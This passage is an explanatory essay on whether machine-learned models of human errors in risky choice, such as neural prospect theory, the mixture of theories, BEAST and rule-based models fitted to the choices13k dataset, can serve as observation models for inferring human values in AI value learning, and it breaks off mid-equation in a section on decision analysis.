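# Can machine-learned models of human choice error serve as observation models for value learning?

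## What is an observation model, and why does value learning need one?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do, so that a machine can act on those wants without anyone having to write them down. Writing them down is hard, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, so AI researchers have turned to human behaviour for information about them. The reward is the set of numbers that represent how much a person values each outcome, and estimating it from behaviour is called reward inference. The best-known form of reward inference is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone performing a task, such as driving, and looks for a reward that would explain the person's actions.

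People make mistakes when they choose. If a diner orders the fish and regrets it, the order looks the same in the data as one from a diner who likes fish. A program that assumes every choice reflects what the person wants will learn these mistakes as preferences. Reward inference therefore needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to imperfect choices. This assumption is the observation model, which gives the probability of each choice under every hypothesis about what the person values.

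*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict behaviour from a person's goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer the goals and beliefs from the behaviour. An inverse model usually contains a forward model. For example, inferring why someone is walking towards a burger joint requires knowing what a hungry person who believes the place is open would do. An observation model is a forward model used for this kind of inference. The formula that predicts a person's choices from a given reward also shows how strongly an observed choice supports each possible reward.

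### From a choice to a reward

Bayes' rule turns the second reading into an inference. Let c be the option a person picked, C the set of options on offer and r a hypothesis about the reward. Then

P(r | c, C) = P(c | r, C) × P(r) / Σ P(c | r′, C) × P(r′)

P(r) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the choice is observed. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses r′ and makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The observation model is the term P(c | r, C), which statisticians call the likelihood. Any assumptions about human psychology enter the calculation through this term. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both rational and irrational models of the person as likelihood functions.

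Actions that don't look like choices can also count as choices. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches off a robot has chosen "off" over doing nothing, and so has compared the robot standing still with what it was about to do. The same rule applies once we specify the alternatives.

By far the most common observation model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

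P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over the options in C. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes ever closer to always picking the best option. With two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

which means that the log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it) equal β times the difference in reward.

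Suppose that A is worth either one unit more than B to a person or one unit less, that the two hypotheses are equally likely, and that the person picks A. With β = 1, someone who values A more would pick it with probability 0.73, and someone who values it less would pick it with probability 0.27. After seeing the choice, the observer therefore assigns probability 0.73 to the hypothesis that the person values A more. With β = 3, the same choice raises that probability to 0.95, because the observer assumes the person is less prone to error.

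Noise of this kind makes choices more informative. A perfect chooser picks A every time, whether A's advantage is tiny or enormous, so the choices reveal only which option is better. A noisy chooser errs more often when the options are close, so the error rate also reveals the size of the gap. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems a perfectly rational agent's behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a noisily rational agent's choice probabilities identify it completely. Inferring the reward this way works only if the errors follow the formula.

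Jeon and colleagues derive noisy rationality from the principle of maximum entropy. If all we assume is that a person gets, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward, then noisy rationality is the model of their choices that adds the fewest further assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the lower the β. This makes noisy rationality a sensible default for an observer who knows roughly how large a person's errors are but nothing about their direction, though psychologists know a good deal about the direction.

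### Why bias does not average out

Suppose a shopper buys one box of cereal a week, either oats or wheat, and values wheat more by half a unit. With β = 1, the shopper buys wheat on 62% of trips. An observer is deciding between two hypotheses, that the shopper values wheat more by half a unit or values oats more by the same amount. After three or four trips, the observer may well favour the wrong one. But wheat purchases increasingly outnumber oats purchases over time, and after 100 trips the odds are typically about 200,000 to 1 in favour of wheat.

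Now suppose the supermarket puts the oats at eye level and the wheat near the floor. The shopper is in a hurry and tends to grab the first box in view, which favours oats as much as an extra unit of reward would. The shopper still prefers wheat but buys it on only 38% of trips. An observer who doesn't know about the shelf placement does the same calculation as before and, after 100 trips, typically arrives at odds of about 200,000 to 1 that the shopper prefers oats. More data, which led the first observer to the right answer, makes this one more certain of a wrong one. Assuming a noisier shopper, with a lower β, doesn't help, because it slows the drift towards the wrong answer but doesn't reverse it.

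An observation model that includes the shelf's effect fixes this. If the observer subtracts one unit from the appeal of whatever stands by the floor, the 38% becomes evidence of a preference for wheat again. But the observer has to know the size of the shelf effect. As long as the boxes stay where they are, a shopper who prefers wheat but grabs what is at eye level makes the same purchases as one who prefers oats and ignores the shelf. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for one simple kind of bias that watching a person's actions can never reveal whether the bias is there.

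Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe noisy rationality as the standard model of human decision-making, but they object that a single fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise, when real judgments err in systematic ways that depend on the context. Chan and colleagues had already studied this problem in simulation. They describe a person by a planner, the function that turns a reward into behaviour, including all biases and errors, and they simulated people whose planners were, for example, short-sighted or overoptimistic. When they inferred the rewards as if these people were merely noisy, the result could be worse than making no inference and keeping the prior. The people were artificial and the worlds tiny, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real shoppers, but its direction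 is what the cereal example would suggest.

### Gambles, and three ideas from decision theory

A better observation model needs an account of human error, and the richest source is the study of how people choose between gambles. In a typical experiment, participants see the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles and choose one, which removes much of the guesswork about what they believe. The experimenter records the choice share, the fraction of choices that went to one gamble over all people and repetitions. The running example will be a choice between a 5% chance of $100 and $7 for certain.

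Expected utility, the classical theory, puts the worth of a gamble at the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes:

EU = Σ p × u(x)

where x is a payoff, p its probability and u the function that gives the person's utility for money. Ho and Griffiths turn this into an observation model by making the probability of choosing a gamble proportional to the exponential of the sum. If u(x) is x to the power 0.88, a gently flattening curve, then $100 has a utility of 57.5, the gamble is worth 2.9 and the certain $7 is worth 5.5. With β = 1, about 7% of choices should go to the gamble.

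Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 because people's choices break this rule in regular ways. The theory changes two things. People judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily. They also behave as if they had transformed the probabilities, by way of a probability weighting function that maps each stated probability to the weight it gets in the decision. The sum becomes

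V = Σ π(p) × v(x)

with π for the weights and v for the value of a gain or loss.

To estimate the two functions, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and a series of certain amounts, and worked out from the switching point what each gamble was worth to each student in cash. These are the median values for a chance of winning $100 and for the same chance of losing it:

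| Chance | Average payoff (gain or loss) | Cash value of the gain | Cash value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | −$23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | −$42 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | −$63 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | −$84 |

Long shots fetched well over their average payoff and near-certainties well under it. When the gamble mixed gains and losses, the median student wanted a possible gain of $101 to accept an even chance of losing $50. Tversky and Kahneman summed up the pattern in two formulas:

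v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The exponents and the 2.25 are medians over the students. With these values, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance gets a weight of 0.79. The gamble in the running example then has a value of 7.6, compared with 5.5 for the certain $7. With β = 1, the gamble's predicted share rises from 7% to 88%.

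For value learning, the difference matters more when we use the example in reverse, to infer values from choices. Suppose a person repeatedly takes the 5% chance of $100 over a sure $7. An observer who assumes expected utility must conclude that the person values $100 more than 20 times as much as $7. With the prospect-theory weight of 0.13, the same behaviour implies only that they value it more than 7.6 times as much. Both observers can explain the choices, but the first attributes them to an outsized appetite for large prizes, while the second concludes that the person may value money quite ordinarily and give long shots too much weight.

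Some choices are hard to explain by any taste for money. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and likelier for some amount:

P(X ≥ t) ≥ P(Y ≥ t) for every amount t, with ">" for at least one t

A 10% chance of $100 dominates a gamble with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the first, whatever the shape of their utility curve, so choosing a dominated gamble is about as clear a sign of error as we can find in choice data.

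The original prospect theory weighted each probability separately, so it could favor the inferior gamble. Two 5% chances at a weight of 0.13 each count for more than one 10% chance at 0.19, and with the curves above the inferior gamble comes out ahead, at 15.1 against 10.7. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this by assuming that people discard obviously dominated gambles before they weigh anything. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, instead applies the weighting function to the chance of getting a given amount or more. The $99 then gets only the difference between 0.19 and 0.13 as its weight, and the dominating gamble wins narrowly. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that people sometimes choose dominated gambles when the dominance is hard to spot, which the new version can no longer explain.

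They also acknowledged that fitting a particular formula to choices tests the theory and the formula together, which makes it hard to tell which one failed. Later researchers used neural networks to learn the shape of such functions from choices over thousands of gambles.

### Two tests for an observation model

Ho and Griffiths want a forward model to be accurate and to generalise to any setting in which an engineer needs a forecast. They say the field has tended to trade one for the other, because expected utility applies everywhere but describes people inaccurately, while the many known biases fit particular situations but give little guidance in new ones. Both requirements concern prediction, and researchers can check them by comparing forecast choice shares with real ones, on problems and people not used to fit the model.

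Value learning also needs the inferred reward to be correct, and a model can predict choices accurately while getting the reward wrong. The observer who didn't consider the shelves, and concluded that the shopper prefers oats by half a unit, predicts that the shopper will buy wheat on 38% of trips. That prediction is exactly right until the supermarket rearranges the cereal or a machine built to help the shopper starts filling the cupboard with oats.

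Recovery of values is also much harder to check than prediction, because nobody can observe a person's true reward. Chan and colleagues explain that asking people what they want doesn't solve this, since the experimenter has to assume in advance which biases affect their answers. They therefore used simulated people, whose true rewards the experimenter knows. As a result, the claims about prediction are based on large numbers of real choices, while the claims about values are based mostly on simulated ones.

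## What have the learned models of risky choice found?

Much of what researchers have learned by fitting neural networks to risky choice comes from one dataset, choices13k, which holds 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 choice problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) released it. Before then, psychologists had at most a few hundred problems, and a neural network (a flexible function with thousands of adjustable weights) needs many more examples than that.

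### The dataset

A computer program wrote the gambles, following the rules of a 2015 forecasting contest for models of choice. Gamble A had at most two possible payoffs. Gamble B paid a fixed amount with some probability and otherwise led to a lottery, which could have several prizes. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 problems, without duplicates or degenerate pairs, and drew the 13,006 from them at random. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human participants, gives one of the problems as an example. One gamble has a 95% chance of $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1, and the other has a 95% chance of $21 and a 5% chance of $23. This problem wasn't written to bring out a particular effect, as psychologists' problems usually are, so a large random sample of problems like it shows how much the well-known effects matter when problems aren't chosen to produce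 them.

*SimBench* reports that 14,711 people in the United States took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and about 17 of them answered a typical question. Each participant made five choices on each of 20 problems. After every choice, the computer drew a payoff from the chosen gamble, and on 16 of the problems it also showed what the other gamble would have paid. Participants earned $0.75 plus a tenth of one payoff picked at random, with a negative payoff counting as zero. A $26 win was therefore worth $2.60, and nobody could lose real money. Bourgin and colleagues removed anyone who picked the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

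The best-known analysis of these data, from 2021, uses only 9,831 of the problems. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, follows the same practice and explains it. The selection leaves out problems that hid the probabilities from participants or gave no feedback about the other gamble. The feedback problems have more responses each, so their choice shares are more precise. But by the fifth choice a participant had seen four results from both gambles, so the shares mix people's reactions to the stated odds with what they learned from experience. Seror notes that a model that doesn't represent learning can capture only the average of the two.

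Earlier datasets were much smaller. The 2015 contest had 90 choice problems and its 2018 successor had 210, by Bourgin and colleagues' count, and many influential psychology papers used a few dozen. Datasets this small cannot reliably rank even existing models. Bourgin and colleagues drew a hundred random samples of 210 problems from choices13k and scored the same theory on each. The theory's error varied widely between samples and stabilized only as the samples grew towards 6,500 problems.

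### From expected utility to an unconstrained network

In 2021, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used the data to test whole families of theories at once (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*). They replaced the hand-written curves in a classic theory's formula with small neural networks, then trained the networks to find the curves that best predicted people's choices. The result is the best available member of that family. They then dropped one assumption at a time and each time measured how much the predictions improved on about 1,000 problems held back from training.

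Each model received two scores. Decision preference accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the model and most participants favour the same gamble. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual choice shares, so a model that is always off by ten percentage points has an error of 0.01.

Expected value, the average payoff, is at the bottom of the hierarchy. Neural expected utility is one step up. It keeps the sum Σ u(x) × p but lets a network learn the utility function u. The formula for noisy rationality turns the two gambles' sums into a choice share, with β fitted to the data. Neural expected utility predicted the majority's choice in 81.41% of problems. The learned utility curve flattens as amounts grow and treats losses differently from gains, much as theorists had proposed, but it predicted choices better than any of their formulas. A quarter of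 the data was enough to learn it.

Neural prospect theory replaces each p in that sum with a learned weight π(p). Accuracy rose to 82.33%, and a fifth of the data was enough to learn a better weighting function than any theorists had proposed. The function overweights small and medium probabilities, but far less than is usual for prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to the problems, which cover a much wider range than those in the classic experiments. An engineer who applied the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from graduate students in 1992 would overestimate how much these participants favor long shots.

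Neural cumulative prospect theory does the same for the 1992 version of prospect theory, which cannot favour a dominated gamble. With as little data as the old contests supplied, the cumulative version predicts choices better than the original. Peterson and colleagues think this explains its popularity. With the full dataset, it predicts them slightly worse.

All these theories compute the worth of a gamble by multiplying and adding. The value-based model drops that assumption and lets one network turn the complete list of payoffs and probabilities into a value:

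P(A) = exp(f(x_A, p_A)) / (exp(f(x_A, p_A)) + exp(f(x_B, p_B)))

Such a model can violate the independence axiom of expected utility, under which anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. Moving to such a model improved predictions more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory had.

The last model gives up the idea that a gamble has a value of its own:

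P(A) = g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B)

Here a single network takes in both gambles and returns the probability of choosing A. It can predict that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its accuracy was 84.81%, and its improvement over the value-based model was the largest in the hierarchy. Peterson and colleagues infer that how people judge a gamble depends substantially on the gamble it is paired with, which is called context dependence. They found the same pattern in a second dataset of 1,000 problems with new participants.

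To find out which part of the context mattered, they went back to the form of prospect theory and let the two curves shift with the situation:

V(A) = Σ u(x, c₁) × π(p, c₂)

The terms c₁ and c₂ stand for the information the curves may depend on. Predictions barely improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it could also depend on the payoffs of the competing gamble. Letting the probability weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles added little. The old approach of multiplying payoffs by weights therefore fits people's choices in this experiment fairly well, provided that the worth of a payoff can change with what the other gamble offers.

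### The mixture of theories

The unconstrained network predicts well, but its weights are hard to interpret and it fits noise when data are scarce. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked for the problems where it beat the classic theories by the most. Two kinds stood out: those where every payoff of one gamble was better than every payoff of the other, and those where participants had to choose between a likely loss and a highly uncertain gamble. Peterson and colleagues guessed that people switch strategies from problem to problem, and built a model called the mixture of theories that does the same.

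The model first checks whether every payoff of one gamble beats every payoff of the other. If so, it skips valuing the gambles and predicts that the same share of people will choose the worse one whether the gap is $1 or $50. It learns that share in training. Under noisy rationality, by contrast, people make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. This part of the model may partly reflect the dataset, choices13k. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) attributes participants' near-indifference in problems where one gamble dominates the other to added decision noise.

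For all other problems the model has two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and two weighting functions, π₁ and π₂. A small network examines both gambles and produces a number m between 0 and 1. A second network does the same and produces k. These gating networks decide how much of each function to use:

u(x) = m × u₁(x) + (1 − m) × u₂(x)

π(p) = k × π₁(p) + (1 − k) × π₂(p)

Each gamble is then worth Σ u(x) × π(p), as in prospect theory, and the noisy choice formula converts the two sums into a choice share. Training adjusts the four functions and the two gating networks together.

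For a choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $7, with the utility curve from before and β = 1, the model predicts that 7% of people will take the gamble if the second network puts all the weight on a function that leaves probabilities alone, and 88% if it puts all the weight on Tversky and Kahneman's function. With an even split (k = ½), the 5% chance gets a weight of 0.09, which gives the gamble a utility of 5.2 against 5.5 for the sure $7, and the model predicts that 42% will gamble. In the fitted model, k depends on both gambles, so the same 5% chance can get more weight in one problem than in another.

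The model learned the shapes of its four functions, two for utility and two for probability weighting. One utility function is roughly symmetric between gains and losses, and the other weighs losses more heavily. One weighting function is a straight line, and the other overweights low probabilities. The gating networks therefore blend something close to expected utility with something close to prospect theory. The size of the best and worst payoffs and the spread between payoffs best predict which utility function the model uses. The worst payoff and the number of losses best predict which weighting function it uses. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the result as prospect theory with loss aversion and probability weighting that depend on context.

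The mixture's accuracy was 84.15%, close to the unconstrained network's 84.81%, and it needed less data to reach a given error. It performed about as well when the gating networks could see only the payoffs. The mixture is awkward to use as an observation model because it has two values for a loss of $50, and how much the loss counts in any one problem depends on the competing gamble.

### When theory beats data

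The ranking of models depends heavily on the amount of data. Peterson and colleagues found that theories devised by people tend to predict choices better than neural networks on datasets of the traditional size, but that the networks overtake them as the datasets grow. They suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simpler than human behaviour.

The strongest of the theories on small data was BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. It replaces the weighting function with a kind of mental sampling, in which a person estimates the average payoff of each gamble and also imagines how it might turn out. The person chooses A over B if

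[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the best estimate of the expected value, ST is the result of imagined outcomes, and e is a random error that makes the choice uncertain. Sampling tools, some of them biased, generate the imagined outcomes and represent four tendencies: assuming the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and avoiding the gamble more likely to bring immediate regret.

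In the running example, the best estimates are $5 for the gamble and $7 for the sure thing. A person who treats the gamble's two outcomes as equally likely values it at $50, which favours the gamble. The other tendencies favour the $7, because it has the better worst case, it is certain to be a gain, and whoever takes it will regret it only one time in twenty. Prospect theory explains a taste for long shots with one curve, while in BEAST that taste appears only if the first tendency outweighs the others.

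In the 2015 contest, BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0099. The winner, a slightly modified BEAST, had an error of 0.0088, and no entry based on prospect theory made the top ten. Standard machine-learning methods had errors between 0.055 and 0.074 when given only the payoffs and probabilities. They did much better when researchers gave them components of BEAST as inputs, an approach that later led to the hybrid model BEAST-GB.

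Bourgin and colleagues used the theory in another way, to pretrain a neural network. They had BEAST predict the choice shares for about 100,000 artificial problems, which required no human participants, and trained the network to reproduce those predictions. They call the resulting imitation of BEAST a cognitive model prior. They then continued training the network on real human choices, in very small steps, so that it would correct the theory without losing what it had learned from BEAST. On the 2015 contest problems, the network's error was 0.0053, compared with a previous best of 0.0070. On the 2018 problems, its error was 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for the contest winner, which the same team had submitted.

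On choices13k, the advantage of pre-training shrank as the training data grew. With 1% of the training data, roughly 100 problems, the pre-trained network had an error of 0.016, while an identical network without pre-training had 0.039. With 4%, the pre-trained network's error fell to 0.0138, slightly better than a random forest (an average over many decision trees) trained on all the data. With all the data, the two networks were nearly level, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. Pre-training on a theory's predictions therefore helps a great deal when there are a few hundred problems to learn from and hardly at all when there are ten thousand. Value learning will often have little data, since a machine learning one person's preferences will rarely see that person make thousands of choices.

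This line of work has close ties to AI safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who argues that machines should learn human preferences instead of pursuing fixed goals, co-authored the 2019 paper. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which fund research on AI risk, supported both the 2019 and 2021 papers, as did the US military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Bourgin and colleagues mention agents "better aligned with human preferences" as one use for good models of choice, but their stated focus is prediction. Neither paper tries to infer what any participant valued.

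### Formulas, explanations and rules

Other researchers have since applied different methods to choices13k, mostly to find models that people can read. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data. Their program starts with a population of formulas, keeps those with the best trade-off between accuracy and length, and produces new ones by swapping and altering parts. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also suggests improvements.

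The search found a form of expected utility, which predicted the majority's choice in 81.3% of problems, and then a longer formula equivalent to prospect theory, which predicted it in 82.4%. The language model had surely been trained on text about prospect theory, and the instructions addressed it as an expert in behavioural decision models, which makes the "rediscovery" less impressive. A formula with eight fitted constants had an error of 0.0200, about the same as prospect theory with neural networks for curves, so more flexible curves do not help prospect theory much. The best formula that Hong and colleagues found goes slightly beyond prospect theory by treating an advantage for gamble A differently from an equal advantage for gamble B. Its error is 0.0190, still far above the mixture of theories' error of about 0.011.

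A language model can also try to explain the choices in words. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a description of two gambles and had it write out its reasoning before predicting the share of people who would choose each one. The model made twelve attempts at each problem and got a higher reward the closer a prediction came to the real choice share. Training made the reasoning in the better attempts more likely, without anyone grading the reasoning itself.

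The trained model had an error of 0.0148 on new problems. Zhu and colleagues cite 0.0113 for the mixture of theories and 0.0204 for neural prospect theory, but the comparison is rough because those models used nearly the entire dataset instead of the 9,831 problems. Around a third of the steps in the explanations were expected value calculations, and around a third were about risk aversion. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty came up less often. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices by an artificial agent that always took the higher expected value, the explanations shifted towards comparing expected values, as they should, but still occasionally mentioned risk aversion.

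These explanations call for caution. The same language model, trained to give only the numbers, predicted human choices just as well, with an error of 0.0144. A smaller model failed to work out expected values in its explanations, but could still learn to predict accurately when it did not have to explain anything. Zhu and colleagues also doubt that their method could have produced prospect theory if the theory had been absent from the language model's training data. The explanations they obtained are a good selection from existing psychology, matched to individual problems.

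Seror's model replaces utility functions with twelve fixed rules, such as "choose the gamble with the higher minimum payoff" or "choose the gamble whose most likely payoff is higher". Others compare the most striking difference between the gambles, or the regret each might cause. One rule always chooses left, and another always chooses right. Each rule recommends a gamble or abstains, and the model learns only how much weight to give each rule, based on a dozen summary statistics of the problem. The always-left and always-right rules together receive 54% of the weight, which Seror interprets partly as inattention and partly as a catch-all for errors in the other rules. The model's mean squared error is 0.0117, compared with 0.0114 for the mixture of theories in the same test.

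The mixture of theories and Seror's model predict nearly the same choice shares from different assumptions. In the mixture, people weigh utilities that shift with the context, while in Seror's model they follow rules of thumb that involve no utilities. This weakens an argument for the mixture. Reichman and colleagues suggest, correctly, that a theory whose assumptions parallel those an unconstrained network has learned will perform about as well as the network. But it doesn't follow that a theory with similar performance has the right assumptions.

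It may also be impossible in practice to extract a readable theory from an accurate network. Reichman and colleagues point to families of simple models for which it is easy to find an accurate predictor but NP-hard to find one of the simple form, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Suppose a shopper buys a car if it has enough of the features that matter to them. A computer can quickly reproduce the shopper's decisions by giving every feature a decimal weight, but sorting the features into those that count and those that don't can be intractable. Whether risky choice is such a case is an open question, but the possibility is a good reason to build the theory in from the start, as Peterson and colleagues did.

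### How large is the gain over prospect theory?

The table compares the main models. The errors for neural expected utility and the models below it come from Seror, who refitted the whole hierarchy and tested it on 50 random splits of the 9,831 problems. The accuracies for those models come from Peterson and colleagues, who didn't report one for every model. The errors and accuracies in the first two rows come from Hong and colleagues, who split the data differently, so small differences between those rows and the rest mean little.

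| Model | Majority choice predicted | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every problem | 50.4% | 0.0488 |
| Expected value with noise | 77.2% | 0.0256 |
| Neural expected utility | 81.41% | 0.0222 |
| Neural cumulative prospect theory | – | 0.0215 |
| Neural prospect theory | 82.33% | 0.0206 |
| Value-based network | – | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent network | 84.81% | 0.0134 |
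| Seror's twelve rules | – | 0.0117 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 0.0114 |
| Boosted decision trees | – | 0.0096 |

The mixture of theories is only slightly more accurate than neural prospect theory, predicting the majority choice correctly in fewer than two more problems per hundred. But its mean squared error is 45% lower, an improvement about six times as large as the one prospect theory makes over expected utility. The typical prediction error falls from 14 percentage points to 11.

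The two measures give different results because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. Prospect theory usually predicts correctly which gamble more people will choose, but it often gets the size of the majority wrong, and the newer models improve mostly on that. The size of the majority matters more for an observation model, because reward inference uses the probability of each choice, and a 60% majority is much weaker evidence of a preference than a 90% majority.

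Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because each choice share is an average over a limited number of people and would differ in another sample. The boosted decision trees, which add up many small if-then rules, show that this unavoidable part is at most about 0.0096. They also show that the context-dependent network, which Peterson and colleagues used to estimate the best possible performance, fell short of it in Seror's refit. Expected value with noise achieves about 60% of the trees' improvement over a constant prediction, compared with 72% for prospect theory and 95% for the mixture of theories. So the learned models close most of the gap that prospect theory leaves, but a crude form of noisy rationality, in which people want money and make mistakes, accounts for more than half of that improvement.

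These figures all describe crowds, but value learning usually concerns one person at a time, and the advantage is much smaller for individuals. Peterson and colleagues took the mixture fitted to everyone's choices, adjusted it to each participant, and tested it on that participant's held-out decisions. Its average error was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 of the best conventional version of prospect theory, adjusted in the same way. The advantage is surely smaller partly because one person's few choices on a problem are much noisier than an average over many people, and no model can predict that noise. Some of the context dependence in the crowd's choices may also come from pooling people who differ. Seror warns that data of this kind cannot distinguish a person who switches between strategies from a population in which different people use different ones.

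## Can a model that predicts choices be used to infer values?

The learned models lack an input that reward inference needs, which is what the person values. Peterson and colleagues define a theory of risky choice as a function that takes in two gambles and returns the probability that a person picks the first, P(choice | gambles). Inferring reward with Bayes' rule requires P(choice | reward, gambles). Given the same gambles, a network trained on choices13k returns the same probability for two people who want different things, because its input includes nothing about them.

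During training, the payoffs made up for this. Every participant played for dollars, so a payoff of 26 both described an outcome and stood in for how much the participant wanted it. Outside the laboratory, an observer can see that a shopper took the oats but has to propose a number for how much the shopper wanted them.

Training a model with the missing input would require choices from people whose rewards differ and are known. Ho and Griffiths describe two studies that used similar data. In one, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained neural networks on the behaviour of artificial agents with different goals, and the networks learned to infer an agent's goals from its actions. In the other, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles on which the goal was worth 10 points and some tiles deducted 2. The experimenters had set the points, so they could check an inferred reward against the true one. The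 estimates were better when participants were also trying to show an observer where the points were. The choices13k data contain no such variation in what people were playing for.

An engineer has three options for using the existing models: re-estimate the utility function for each person, feed candidate rewards into the model in place of payoffs, or give a language model that simulates people a goal to act on.

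### Re-estimating the utility function

Neural prospect theory has separate parts for utility, probability weighting and noise. An observer can keep the last two as fitted to the crowd and put a candidate reward r where the learned utility was:

V(A) = Σ π(p) × r(x)

Applying the noisy choice formula to V(A) and V(B) makes this a full observation model. It assumes that people want different things but distort probabilities and make random errors in the same way.

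The fitted weights can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a person is indifferent between $50 for sure and a 60% chance of $100, and that their utility for money is a power function, x^a. Under expected utility, indifference means

50^a = 0.60 × 100^a

which gives a = 0.74, a curve that flattens as amounts grow. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function gives a 60% chance a weight of 0.47. With 0.47 in place of 0.60, a comes out at 1.08, a curve that bends very slightly upwards. The first observer concludes that the person gets less and less from each extra dollar, and the second that the person values money almost in proportion to its amount and is put off by the odds.

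Suppose a machine must now choose for this person between $45 for sure and a 50% chance of $100. It uses the inferred utilities and the 50% probability without weighting it. With an exponent of 0.74, the gamble is worth about $39, so the machine takes the $45. With 1.08, the gamble is worth about $53, so it gambles. The person might have only a weak preference between the two. Prospect theory gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, so someone with an exponent of 1.08 would value the gamble at just under $45 and narrowly prefer the sure money. The machine using 1.08 therefore departs from what the person would do. This choice treats the weighting as a mistake rather than part of what the person wants, an assumption that needs its own defence.

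The result is also sensitive to the probability weights. Peterson and colleagues found much less distortion of probabilities than the classic studies did. If a 60% chance had a weight of 0.55, a value between the two findings, the exponent would be 0.86 and the gamble would be worth about $45, so the machine would be indifferent between the options.

Keeping the crowd's β fixes the unit of the reward. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine both. If a person is twice as consistent as the average participant, the inferred differences in reward are twice as large as they should be. A machine that serves only this person would still rank their gambles correctly, but one that weighs their interests against somebody else's would give this person's interests double weight.

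Some of the most accurate models have no utility function to re-estimate. The unconstrained network turns two gambles directly into a probability. Seror's model uses twelve fixed rules, and Seror proves that choice shares can identify how much weight each rule gets, because different rules favour different gambles from one problem to the next. Inverting the model this way recovers a person's habits of choosing rather than their values. The always-left and always-right rules, which together hold more than half the weight, carry no information about what anyone wants. At the average weights, the gamble on the left has a 74% chance of being chosen if all ten other rules favour it and a 28% chance if none do. A single choice can therefore shift the odds between two hypotheses about the reward by a factor of at most 2.8.

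### Correcting utilities in decision analysis

Decision analysts, who measure a client's utilities in order to recommend a choice, encountered this problem long before value learning researchers did. They have two standard methods for measuring utilities. In the certainty equivalence method, the analyst describes a gamble and asks the client what sure amount would be just as good. In the probability equivalence method, the analyst names a sure amount and asks what chance of a larger prize would be just as good. The "60%" in the $50 example could be an answer to this second question. Both methods would produce the same utilities if people followed expected utility theory, but in practice the results differ systematically.

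Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed keeping expected utility for recommending choices and using prospect theory to interpret the client's answers. They corrected the utilities from both methods with published estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion, and in their experiment the discrepancy between the methods disappeared. This applies the first of the engineer's three options to real people, since the distortions come from earlier studies of other participants and only the utilities are specific to the client.

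Loss aversion can matter even when no amount on offer is negative. Someone who thinks of the sure $50 as already theirs may see the gamble as a 60% chance of gaining another $50 and a 40% chance of losing the $50 they have. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, and their factor of 2.25 for losses, indifference then means

0.47 × (u(100) − u(50)) = 2.25 × 0.39 × (u(50) − u(0))

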